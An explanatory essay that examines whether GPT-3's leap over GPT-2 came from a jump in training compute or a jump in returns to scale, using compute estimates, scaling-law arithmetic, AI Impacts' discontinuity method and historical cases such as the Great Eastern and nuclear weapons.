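# GPT-3's scale: a jump in training investment or a jump in returns

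## GPT-2, GPT-3 and what goes into training a language model

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, programs that continue a piece of text. The American company OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. Their designs are nearly identical, but GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers where GPT-2 has 1.5 billion, and OpenAI used roughly 170 times as much computation to train it. GPT-3 could also do many things that GPT-2 could not. That gain may have come from an unusually large increase in what OpenAI put into training, or from each unit of input producing more improvement than before. It is also possible that neither happened, and that GPT-3 was about as capable as earlier progress suggested it would be.

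### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. After "The capital of France is", a decent model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over tens of thousands of other tokens. To produce writing, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

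The probabilities come out of a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Some of the numbers in the chain represent the input text. The others, called parameters, stay the same whatever the text is. Before training, the parameters are random, so the first predictions are worthless. The training program runs the network on real text, compares the probabilities with the token that follows, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. GPT-3's training program based each shift on an average across 3.2 million tokens, so training on 300 billion tokens took roughly 94,000 shifts.

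Training a language model to predict the next word doesn't require people to label the text, because the text already contains that word. *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, says the model was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text.

The loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. At each position in a text, the score is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The score is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The loss is the average score over a large body of text, preferably text that the developers kept out of training.

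Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so it measures the same thing on another scale. It is roughly the number of equally likely options that would give the same loss. If a model always divided its probability evenly among 20 tokens, including the correct one, its loss would be ln 20, about 3.0, and its perplexity would be 20.

GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 on the Penn Tree Bank, a collection of text older than the modern internet. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported 20.5 on the same collection. Neither model was specially trained for it. The improvement is a drop of 15 points in perplexity, which is equivalent to a drop in loss from 3.58 to 3.02 and looks much smaller on a graph when plotted as loss.

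### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP per second is a different thing, the speed of a chip.)

For models like these there is a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, the network makes a prediction by multiplying each parameter by some number and adding the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter for every token. The backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, takes about twice as much arithmetic, adding another 4 FLOP. "Tokens" means tokens processed,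 not the size of the collection, so text that the program goes over several times is counted each time.

GPT-3 has, more exactly, 174.6 billion parameters, and it trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion = 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues give the same figure in their table of training compute. The rule leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another. This part grows with the length of the text, but for a network as wide as GPT-3 it adds only a percent or two.

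We can check this total against the hardware OpenAI used. According to *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI ran 10,000 Nvidia V100 graphics processors for 14.8 days. To complete 3.14 × 10²³ operations in that time, each chip must have averaged about 25 trillion per second, a fifth of the V100's rated peak of 125 trillion. That is low but believable. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and Epoch AI puts the usual range for big training runs at 30 to 50 percent of peak. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) estimates that the training used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity, drawing on OpenAI's own measurements of the chips' speed and power.

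### The two models side by side

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2019 | May 2020 |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | 40 GB of web pages, about 10 billion tokens | Web pages, books and Wikipedia, about 500 billion tokens |
| Tokens processed in training | Unpublished | 300 billion |
| Context length | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Hardware | 32 TPUv3 for a week, by a second-hand report | V100s, reportedly 10,000 for 14.8 days |
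| Training compute | Roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP (estimate) | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP |

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model over worries about misuse, releasing smaller versions first. It released the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November 2019. By then, others had already released larger language models, as OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT-2 1.5B release*.

Both models are transformers, a type of neural network built around an operation called attention. Attention lets the calculation for one token draw on the tokens before it, with weights that depend on the text. The context length is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Brown and colleagues state that they used GPT-2's architecture, except that GPT-3 alternates layers of ordinary attention with layers in which each token draws only on a narrower band of the text, which saves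 computation. They call the rest a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who could think of only one change to the model, the doubled context length, and was not quite sure even of that. GPT-3's abilities are therefore hard to attribute to a new invention in the network itself.

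The training data changed in kind as well as in amount. GPT-2 was trained only on WebText, a collection of web pages that OpenAI found by following links. For GPT-3, OpenAI took Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, filtered it for resemblance to text of known quality, and removed near-duplicates. It then added a larger version of WebText, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but through less than half of the filtered Common Crawl, because OpenAI did not sample the sources in proportion to their size. Most of the text GPT-3 processed was therefore new to it, whereas GPT-2 probably went over the same pages many times.

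### How much compute GPT-2 took

Brown and colleagues leave GPT-2 out of their table of training compute, and OpenAI has never published how long GPT-2 trained. Its parameter count is known, but the number of tokens it processed (the size of WebText times the number of passes over it) is not.

Forty gigabytes of English is about 10 billion tokens, at the usual four bytes per token. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019), which argues that repeated passes waste computation when fresh text is plentiful, lists GPT-2's number of passes as unreported and offers two candidates, 20 and 100. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) worked out about 42 from second-hand data while trying to reproduce a GPT-2 model, but calls the numbers shaky. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) gives a far lower total, 28 billion tokens, which it presents as the size of WebText, estimated by comparison with GPT-3's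 data. That can hardly be the corpus size, because Brown and colleagues list even the *expanded* WebText at only 19 billion tokens.

GPT-2's training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, report that GPT-2 was trained for one week on 32 TPUv3 chips (the TPU is Google's processor for neural networks), citing a comment by GPT-2's authors on Reddit. Google rates the chip at 123 trillion operations per second. At 30 to 50 percent of that speed, 32 chips perform between 0.7 and 1.2 × 10²¹ operations in a week. But the total would be four times higher if the 32 "chips" were devices with four chips each. Strubell and colleagues price each one at up to $8 an hour, which was Google's 2019 list price for a four-chip device.

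Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) puts the increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 at about 250-fold, but doesn't show the calculation. Anthropic's founding team includes people who led the training of GPT-3, so they may well know how long GPT-2 trained, but the company describes its compute figures only as best estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | GPT-2's compute (FLOP) | GPT-3's compute as a multiple |
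|---|---|---|
| 28 billion tokens (*Inverse Scaling*) | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 1,200 |
| 32 single chips for a week | 0.7–1.2 × 10²¹ | 260–440 |
| Anthropic's ratio | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 250 |
| 20 passes over 10 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 170 |
| 32 four-chip devices for a week | 2.9–4.8 × 10²¹ | 65–110 |
| 42 passes (Thomas) | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 80 |
| 100 passes | 9.3 × 10²¹ | 34 |

The top and bottom rows of the table look wrong. The top row depends on the doubtful figure for WebText's size. For the bottom row to be right, even four-chip devices would have had to run at 97 percent of their peak for a whole week, which nobody achieves.

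Brown and colleagues say they scaled up the length of training, which favours the higher of the remaining ratios. If they meant tokens, GPT-2 must have processed fewer than GPT-3's 300 billion, and since GPT-3 has 113 times the parameters, the ratio would have to be above 113. One of their smaller models also supports the higher ratios. They trained a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2 has, on the full 300 billion tokens, and the large version took 132 times as much compute.

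A reasonable central estimate is that GPT-3 took about 170 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, though anything from 65 to 440 times is possible. That range is wide but not unusually so. Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,700 models, allows for an error of a factor of ten in either direction in entries it labels "likely", its middle grade of confidence. Even the lowest figure means OpenAI increased its training compute more than sixtyfold in fifteen months.

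### What came out

Much of the attention went to what OpenAI calls few-shot performance. In a few-shot test, the experimenter gives the model a prompt containing solved examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one. The model's parameters don't change. With such examples, GPT-3 could translate, unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic, and it wrote short news articles that people had difficulty telling from those written by humans.

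Before GPT-3, the usual way to get strong results on such tasks was to train the model further on thousands of examples of each one. GPT-2 had some ability without this extra training, but OpenAI called its reading comprehension and translation "rudimentary". GPT-3 was also weak on some tasks, including some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, Gwern recalls that many people, including Gwern, had expected such an increase in size to run into diminishing returns, and that it did not. GPT-3 took far more training investment than GPT-2 and was more capable, but this leaves open whether the return per unit of investment changed.

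## How a jump in inputs differs from a jump in returns

OpenAI may have got from GPT-2 to GPT-3 by moving a long way along an existing curve, or the curve itself may have changed. A formula helps to keep these possibilities apart:

P = f(C, A)

P is performance by some measure, such as loss. C is the amount of resources used in training, which here means compute. A stands for methods, meaning the network's design, the training procedure, and the choice of text. The function f gives the performance that results from a given amount of compute and a given set of methods.

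Performance can leap for three reasons. In an input jump, a developer uses far more compute than the earlier trend suggested, while f stays the same. In a jump in returns, compute grows at its usual rate but enters a range where f is unusually steep or has a break, so an ordinary increase improves performance much more than the previous one did. Third, someone may find a better method that gets more performance out of the same compute.

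Strictly speaking, returns to scale are discontinuous only if f is steep or has a break. A better method may improve small and large models by the same proportion, in which case extra compute has the same effect as before.

The unit of C matters too. Suppose chips become five times cheaper, so a developer gets much more compute for the same money as last year. If C is measured in money, the cheaper chips count towards returns, as better methods do, because they change how much each dollar buys.

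### Cases from older technologies

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends, and some of them fit the formula well.

The steamship *Great Eastern* seems to have weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. As far as Grace could tell, it was built because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea. This looks like a jump in inputs, because Brunel used much more of everything. The ship ran at a loss for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

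The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is closer to a break in f. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so averaged roughly four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner, so a gain in range no larger than earlier ones produced a large jump in the record.

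A better method improved superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. The highest temperature at which any known material did this had risen slowly since 1911. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvin. The material was surprising, but the temperature was not far above the trend. A related ceramic reached over 90 kelvin the next year.

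Many cases are mixed, and nuclear weapons are the obvious example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. Grace lists three factors: a newly discovered physical process, a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and a threshold, since a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. All three terms of the formula changed at about the same time, and the changes weren't independent, because the American government would hardly have paid for the project without the physics.

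### Returns to scale and elasticity

In economics, returns to scale describe how a factory's output changes when all its inputs grow by the same factor. If doubling the machines and workers more than doubles output, the factory has increasing returns. If output exactly doubles, returns are constant, and if it falls short of double, returns are decreasing.

Elasticity measures the same thing more precisely. It is the percentage change in output for each 1% change in input, when the change is small. A factory with an elasticity of 1 has constant returns, and one with an elasticity below 1 has decreasing returns.

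For a language model the natural output is loss, which falls as compute grows, so the elasticity is negative. Suppose that loss follows this rule:

L = k × C^(−0.05)

A rule of this form, with the input raised to a fixed power, is a power law. An exponent of 0.05 is close to those that researchers have measured for real language models. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln k − 0.05 × ln C

which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Its slope, −0.05, is the elasticity. One percent more compute lowers the loss by about 0.05 percent, and this is equally true for a tiny model and a huge one. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4 percent. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times.

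The elasticity is constant, but the gains still shrink. Suppose one unit of compute gives a loss of 3.00. Going from 1 unit to 5 lowers the loss by 0.23 and takes 4 extra units. Going from 5 to 25 lowers it by 0.21 and takes 20 more, and going from 25 to 125 lowers it by 0.20 and takes another 100. Per extra unit of compute, each step therefore lowers the loss by less than a fifth as much as the step before.

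So a language model on this curve has decreasing returns, in the economist's sense, from the start. Gwern remembers people expecting GPT-3 to run into diminishing returns, but they presumably meant something stronger, that the curve would flatten and the elasticity would shrink towards zero. A jump in returns is a sudden increase in the size of the elasticity. The elasticity could rise from 0.05 to 0.10 and returns would still decrease steeply.

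These numbers depend on how we measure inputs and outputs. Doubling both parameters and tokens quadruples the compute, so if the two grow together, treating them as the inputs gives an elasticity of −0.10 from the same curve. The elasticity of perplexity with respect to compute is −0.05 × L, which is −0.15 at a loss of 3 and −0.10 at a loss of 2. A constant elasticity for loss therefore implies an elasticity for perplexity that slowly shrinks in magnitude as loss falls. Neither choice of unit can introduce a break into a smooth curve, because the conversions are also smooth.

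### One fall in loss with three possible causes

Suppose the compute of the largest model normally grows by a factor of 5 each year. Under the power law above, the loss then normally falls by about 8 percent each year, since 5^(−0.05) is 0.923. But in one year, it falls by about 15 percent.

A jump in inputs could explain this. If compute grew by a factor of 25 that year instead of 5, the loss would be multiplied by 25^(−0.05), or 0.851. A jump in returns could also explain it. If compute grew by the usual factor of 5 but the exponent over that range was 0.10 instead of 0.05, the loss would be multiplied by 5^(−0.10), which is also 0.851 because 25 is 5 squared. Finally, someone might have found a method that makes each unit of compute as effective as five were before.

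| Year | Compute if there was an input jump | Compute if returns or methods changed | Loss in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 2.55 |
| 3 | 625 | 125 | 2.17 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 625 | 2.01 |

(For year 4, the table assumes that compute growth and the exponent both go back to normal, and that developers keep any new method.)

A chart of loss against time uses only the first and last columns, so it looks identical in all three cases.

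A chart of loss against compute distinguishes the two kinds of jump better. After an input jump, all five points lie on the old line, with an unusually wide gap between two of them. If returns or methods changed, the first three points lie on the old line and the last two fall below it. In that case, the loss at 125 units of compute is 2.17, compared with 2.36 on the old line.

A jump in returns and a better method still look the same on this chart, because the largest models have the same compute and the same loss in both cases. To tell them apart, a developer has to train a small model with the new recipe, using, say, 25 units of compute. If the method improved, the loss will be 2.36, well below the 2.55 that the old recipe gave. If f only became steep above 25 units, the loss will be 2.55 again. Training a few more models between 25 and 125 units would also show whether the curve is steep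 over the whole range or drops suddenly somewhere in it.

The same sums fit in one line of what economists call growth accounting:

ln(old loss ÷ new loss) = exponent × ln(new compute ÷ old compute) + gain from methods

In a normal year of the example, the right-hand side is 0.05 × ln 5, or 0.080. In the exceptional year it is 0.161. The extra 0.080 can come from faster growth in compute, a larger exponent, or the last term, which in practice is rarely zero because methods improve a little every year.

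Comparing GPT-2 directly with GPT-3 is a weak test of whether returns changed. OpenAI trained the two models on different text, which counts as a change in methods, and GPT-2's training compute is uncertain, so GPT-3 may have used anywhere from 65 to 440 times as much. With an exponent of 0.05, loss should fall by 19 percent at the low end of that range and 26 percent at the high end. The difference is nearly as large as a normal year's progress in the example, so an error in GPT-2's compute could be mistaken for a modest change in returns. The smaller versions of GPT-3 make a better comparison because OpenAI trained them with the same methods and published the compute for each.

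### The 2020 dispute over GPT-3

Forecasters argued over GPT-3 in October 2020, five months after OpenAI announced it. One of them had tried to estimate how often technologies progress in sudden jumps, and had suggested in passing that GPT-3 might be such a jump for language models. Another disagreed, for roughly these reasons:

1. Researchers at OpenAI had found a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss of a language model from the resources that go into it.
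2. OpenAI tested with GPT-3 whether the law would keep holding at a much larger scale, and it did.
3. If performance follows a smooth law, it can jump only when the resources jump.
4. The investment in GPT-3 was in line with earlier growth.
5. So GPT-3 was not a discontinuity in perplexity.

The same forecaster added that even if the investment *had* jumped, this would be quite different from a technological discontinuity. We can judge in advance whether an investment jump is likely by estimating how much money developers have and how much they might spend, but we can't predict a technological discontinuity this way.

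We can infer a jump in resources from a smooth law, at least if methods changed little. In the growth accounting above, if the exponent is constant and the last term is small, only compute can explain an exceptional year. But the inference also requires the law to hold all the way up to GPT-3's scale, which has to be measured. The researchers' expectation that it would hold is some evidence, because it is harder to adjust a curve to suit the data when it is drawn in advance than when it is fitted afterwards.

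The claim that investment had not jumped was the weak point. Its author admitted not knowing the exact numbers and allowed that investment in language models might have jumped earlier, in 2018 or 2019, but doubted even that. The forecaster who had called GPT-3 a possible discontinuity replied that OpenAI had spent more money and built a much larger model than other groups had, sooner than expected. This is a disagreement about C and gives no reason to think that f changed. If the reply is right, perplexity may well have jumped, and the larger budget would be the cause.

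Another objection was that the scaling law, and what the researchers believed about it, don't matter to whether GPT-3 was a discontinuity. On this view, we should look at how far GPT-3 lowered the best perplexity on large collections of internet text and how long its training took. Korzekwa (2020) uses the word similarly in *Description vs simulated prediction*, to mean progress that came at least ten years earlier than the previous trend would have brought it, whatever caused it.

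The objection seems right as a matter of definition, since a record that jumps because someone spent a fortune has still jumped. The reply was to keep the distinction anyway, because an investment jump "feels quite different" from a technological one. The metric alone can establish that progress was sudden. The reply is a reasonable answer to a different question, how to predict the next model, which also requires knowing what caused the jump.

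Korzekwa uses the transatlantic telegraph to show how much it can help to know the cause of a jump. The first cable, laid in 1858, was extremely slow and worked for about a month. The second, eight years later, was nearly as large an advance relative to the trend as the first had been over sending letters by ship. Yet it performed about as well as a typical good cable of its day. A forecaster in the early 1860s would have done better to ask who might pay for another attempt than to extrapolate from past message speeds. Similarly, a forecaster considering a language model on a known scaling law would ask how much money someone will put into the next training run.

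Another critic pointed out that jumps in investment had caused several of the historical discontinuities that researchers had collected. If those count, it seems arbitrary to exclude GPT-3 because only its budget was unusual. The defender of the distinction accepted this history but argued that if some past jumps came from sudden investment, and sudden investment in AI is unlikely in the near future, then jumps in AI should be rarer than the historical record suggests.

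That inference is valid, but it relies heavily on ruling out a sudden investment. The defender offered a rough calculation that even a giant secret state project would put AI only a few years ahead of its trend. The *Great Eastern* shows why such an argument is needed. Anyone judging by profit alone would have thought it very unlikely that someone would build a ship five times heavier than all others. The ship did lose money, but it was built anyway.

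One participant thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was of little use, because with enough records and hindsight, people can find some quantity that rose smoothly before almost any upheaval. European shipbuilding may have progressed gradually, but the Aztecs and the Tokugawa Japanese had not watched it happen and had no chance to adjust. The person who made the original estimate replied that the label was still informative, since they had judged that 12 of 50 technologies had big discontinuities and 18 probably had none.

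The complaint is fair about surprise, since a small group at OpenAI could have expected GPT-3's loss while the model astonished almost everyone else. But only the relation between compute and loss can show whether returns changed, and that relation doesn't depend on what anyone expected. Another suggestion was that GPT-3 could have improved continuously in perplexity and still have jumped in something more important, such as reasoning or writing code. The scaling-law argument was about perplexity, and its defender agreed that it didn't cover those abilities.

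### Causes, warning signs and limits

People care about sudden jumps in AI mostly because of what could follow. AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's and Korzekwa's work, notes that a discontinuity on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability) could help one party gain a decisive strategic advantage. The kind of jump affects how much warning others would get and whether they could catch up.

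An input jump starts with a decision to spend more or with cheaper hardware. Buying, installing and powering the chips leaves traces even if the developer says nothing. The result is also predictable if f is known. A developer who plans to multiply compute by 10,000 can first multiply it by 100, at one percent of the cost of the full run, and check that the loss matches the scaling law's prediction.

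With a jump in returns, the same trial could be misleading. In the example above, the models with 1, 5 and 25 units of compute lie exactly on the old line. Anyone extending that line to 125 units would predict a loss of 2.36, but the actual loss would be 2.17, and no unusual spending beforehand would give them reason to doubt the prediction.

A jump in returns may still be foreseeable. Grace argues that people could have predicted the jump in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic, which came with the first intercontinental ballistic missile in 1957. Such a missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can reach another continent only if it is going extremely fast when it starts coasting. Rockets were improving faster than planes, so anyone following both trends could have worked out that the speed record would jump once rockets had the range. But they would have needed to know where that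 threshold was and why it was there, which a graph of past transatlantic speeds would not have shown.

Other researchers, at least, usually get some warning of better methods, because people try new ideas on small models first. Developers then scale up what works, and the best performance rises over several steps. For example, researchers had trained transformers of modest size before OpenAI built GPT-2. A developer who keeps a new method secret can still surprise everyone else.

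The two kinds of jump also have different limits. Money runs out quickly when compute grows by a factor of 25 every year. If a training run costs $5 million and the price of compute stays the same, four years of such growth raise the cost to about $2 trillion, compared with about $3 billion if compute grows by a factor of 5 each year. A developer can therefore afford an occasional input jump but cannot keep making them, and rivals can follow only if they can raise similar sums.

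A jump in returns doesn't require that extra spending. Every developer whose ordinary growth in compute reaches the steep range gets the benefit, so a lead may not last long. The length of the steep range limits the gains, and nobody can determine that length from the first model to enter it. In the example, the loss in year 4 would be 1.85 if the exponent stayed at 0.10 for another year of normal growth in compute, and 2.01 if it went back to 0.05.

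## How to measure a jump against a trend

To call a rise in compute a jump, we need to know how much compute would have been used if the earlier trend had continued, and have a unit for the excess. AI Impacts measures the excess by how many years earlier a development arrived than it would have at the old rate of progress.

### Years of progress at the old rate

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the procedure with invented numbers. Five years ago, a technology stood at 600 units and was improving by two units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the development came 95 years early.

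The method subtracts the years that have passed, so catching up to the trend doesn't count as a jump. If a field makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's expected progress all at once, it has only returned to its old trend.

AI Impacts calculates the old rate as the average between the last record before the new development and an earlier record, which the researchers choose by judgment. They assume that progress is linear or exponential unless the data clearly look like something else, and in doubtful cases they lean towards exponential. If progress suddenly speeds up, they wait for two surprising records in a row before treating the faster rate as the new trend.

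AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. Many developments pass these thresholds only because the earlier data points were too few or too scattered to show a clear trend. A researcher therefore also judged, without a formula, whether each development clearly departed from an established trend. AI Impacts calls the ones that did "robust".

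Most candidates fail the test. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the project's main page, covers 38 trends (Grace's article gives both 37 and 38). The researchers found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more but judged only 20 of them robust. Fourteen were both robust and large, and these came from ten events. Because the team looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, these counts give at most an upper bound on how common jumps are in technology generally.

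### The formula for exponential trends

Compute for training AI grows by multiplication, so a fixed number of units per year is the wrong yardstick. If a quantity normally grows by a factor *g* each year, then *n* more years multiply it by *g*ⁿ. To find how early a value came, we set expected × *g*ⁿ equal to actual and solve for *n*:

years ahead = ln(actual ÷ expected) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

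For example, if a quantity doubles every year and comes in at eight times the expected value, it is three years ahead.

The size of a jump, measured in years of earlier progress, can depend heavily on whether the earlier trend is treated as linear or exponential. The longest suspension bridge span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, and in 1931 the George Washington Bridge added more than 500 metres. Korzekwa treats the earlier growth as linear, at 3.8 metres a year, which puts the bridge more than a century ahead of the trend, a large discontinuity. An exponential trend through the same two points grows by about 1.1 percent a year and puts an extra 500 metres only about 54 years ahead, a moderate discontinuity.

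The faster a trend, the fewer years a given multiple is worth:

| Normal growth | Years ahead at 10 times the expected value | At 100 times | At 10,000 times | Multiple needed to be ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent a year | 231 | 463 | 926 | 1.1 |
| Doubling every two years | 6.6 | 13 | 27 | 32 |
| 5 times a year | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 9.8 million |
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 42 billion |

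AI Impacts' thresholds suit slow trends like the size of ships. When compute normally grows fivefold a year, a developer would need almost ten million times the expected amount to be ten years ahead of the trend, which is not feasible. A model with a hundred times the expected compute would be less than three years ahead and wouldn't count as even a moderate discontinuity, though hardly anyone would call it ordinary. For fast trends, it is better to give the multiple as well as the number of years.

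Applying the formula to compute and loss separately also helps to distinguish an input jump from a jump in returns. In the invented example of the previous section, the loss was one year ahead of its trend in every case. After the input jump, compute was one year ahead too, but when returns or methods changed instead, compute was on trend. So if performance is further ahead of its trend than compute is, more compute can't be the whole explanation.

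### A state project 10,000 times as expensive

During the 2020 argument over GPT-3, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah estimated how far a giant state project could put AI ahead of its trend (in the comments on Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities*, 2020). Shah imagined an American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project that had been running for five years and would finish the next day. Shah put its cost at about $1 trillion, 10,000 times the roughly $100 million cost of AI projects at the time.

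Shah took the trend from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Multiplying compute by 10,000 takes 13.3 doublings, or 45 months at that pace, so the project would be a jump of slightly under four years. Shah doubted that this would count as even a small discontinuity under AI Impacts' method.

That is correct, but at such a growth rate the method would hardly detect any jumps. The growth rate also soon looked wrong. The essay *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found that the compute of the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when OpenAI's trend implied about ten doublings. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Shah's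 project would be 5.7 years ahead at that rate and 6.6 years ahead with fourfold annual growth, so about six years is a fair estimate.

Shah also compared a multiple of spending with a trend in compute. This works only if 10,000 times the money buys 10,000 times the compute, which is doubtful because chip production is limited. Measured against the trend in spending instead, the jump is somewhat larger. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate a budget 10,000 times the normal one is 7.4 years ahead of the trend.

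The exact budget matters less. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* puts the cost of America's first nuclear weapons at roughly 1 percent of GDP in 1943, spread over a few years. The same share of American GDP in 2020 would have been about $200 billion, a fifth of Shah's figure. If compute grows fivefold a year, a budget one-fifth the size reduces the answer by one year.

Shah's conclusion still holds after these corrections, in the sense that the jump stays below ten years. But six years is a long time in this field. Epoch AI reports that the training compute of leading language models grew about 10,000-fold between 2020 and 2026. In 2020, Shah's project would have had roughly the training compute that leading developers reached in 2026.

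### The *Great Eastern*

Brunel made the *Great Eastern* so large because early steamships struggled to carry enough coal for long voyages. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Great Eastern*, he thought a big enough ship could carry all the coal it needed to reach India or Australia without stopping for more. Geometry favours this idea, because doubling a hull's length while keeping its proportions lets it hold eight times as much but only quadruples the surface that drags through the water.

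According to *Great Eastern*, on the website History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications, investors formed the Eastern Steam Navigation Company in 1851 to serve the growing trade with Australia. The company needed a government mail contract to be viable, but in March 1852 the government gave the contracts to P&O, a rival that had asked a higher price. The company was then open to other proposals, and it took up Brunel's.

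The ship ruined the company before construction was finished. New owners reduced its coal space and put the ship on the route to North America, where its enormous range was no use. Brunel's earlier and much smaller ship, the *Great Britain*, made 32 voyages to Australia between 1852 and 1875, according to the economist Hatton.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* gives the *Great Eastern*'s size as 22,990 tons by "builder's old measurement", an estimate of cargo capacity based on a ship's length and width. The researchers had no long record of the world's largest ships, so they compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships, which had reached 3,759 tons in 1852. This substitute is reasonable because the largest ship in the world was only about 4 percent bigger than the largest of these warships three years before the *Great Eastern*'s launch in 1858. The *Great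 Eastern* was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in tonnage and 407 years ahead in weight.

These figures depend heavily on how slowly warships had been growing. The ship was about six times the expected size, and the 416 years imply a trend of about 0.4 percent a year. If ships had been growing fivefold a year, as training compute does now, the same excess would have equaled 13 months of growth.

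The number of years a ship is ahead of the trend also depends on the curve fitted to the data. A hyperbola fits the warship data well. Its growth rate keeps rising until the curve becomes vertical at a definite date, when it predicts ships of unlimited size. For tonnage that date is about 1869, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most about 11 years ahead, however big it was. The *Great Eastern*, launched that year, was 11 years ahead for tonnage and 13 years ahead for weight, where the curve becomes vertical slightly later.

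Neither curve predicted when other ships would catch up with the *Great Eastern*. The exponential implied that ships would reach its tonnage around 2270, and the hyperbola implied that they would by 1869. A longer ship appeared in 1899, one with a larger gross tonnage in 1901, and one that could carry more passengers in 1913. "Four hundred years ahead" describes the ship's position relative to the old trend and was a poor forecast of when others would match it.

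AI Impacts still counts the *Great Eastern* among its ten robust large cases, which seems right. The low figures of 11 and 13 years come from a curve on which higher figures are impossible, and no other ship of the time was close to its size. The *Great Eastern* was so much larger than other iron ships, which were of ordinary size, because its backers paid for a much larger ship. It also needed an iron hull, since the largest wooden ships were already at the limit of what wood could bear.

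### Nuclear explosives

Before 1945, an army could get a bigger explosion by buying more TNT, but this didn't increase the energy released per kilogram. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes this jump to the enormous gap between the energy in chemical reactions and the energy in nuclear ones. The researchers don't think the chain reaction explains it, although people often attribute the sudden progress to the critical mass that a chain reaction requires.

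Before 1945, explosives improved by about 0.14 percent a year. At that rate, the formula gives a rough estimate of 5,600 years to go from twice the power of TNT to 4,500 times its power. AI Impacts used more exact data and got about 7,000. With a linear trend, or an exponential that leaves out early gunpowder, the answer is still over 3,000 years, so the choice of curve hardly matters here.

The size of a jump depends heavily on the metric, though. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram, but perhaps not ahead at all in energy per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that each additional bomb in the 1940s cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars. Spreading the whole cost of the Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises the figure to $111,000. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate about $5,600 for the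 same energy. The comparison is rough, because the older prices cover only the explosive material and not the rest of a bomb.

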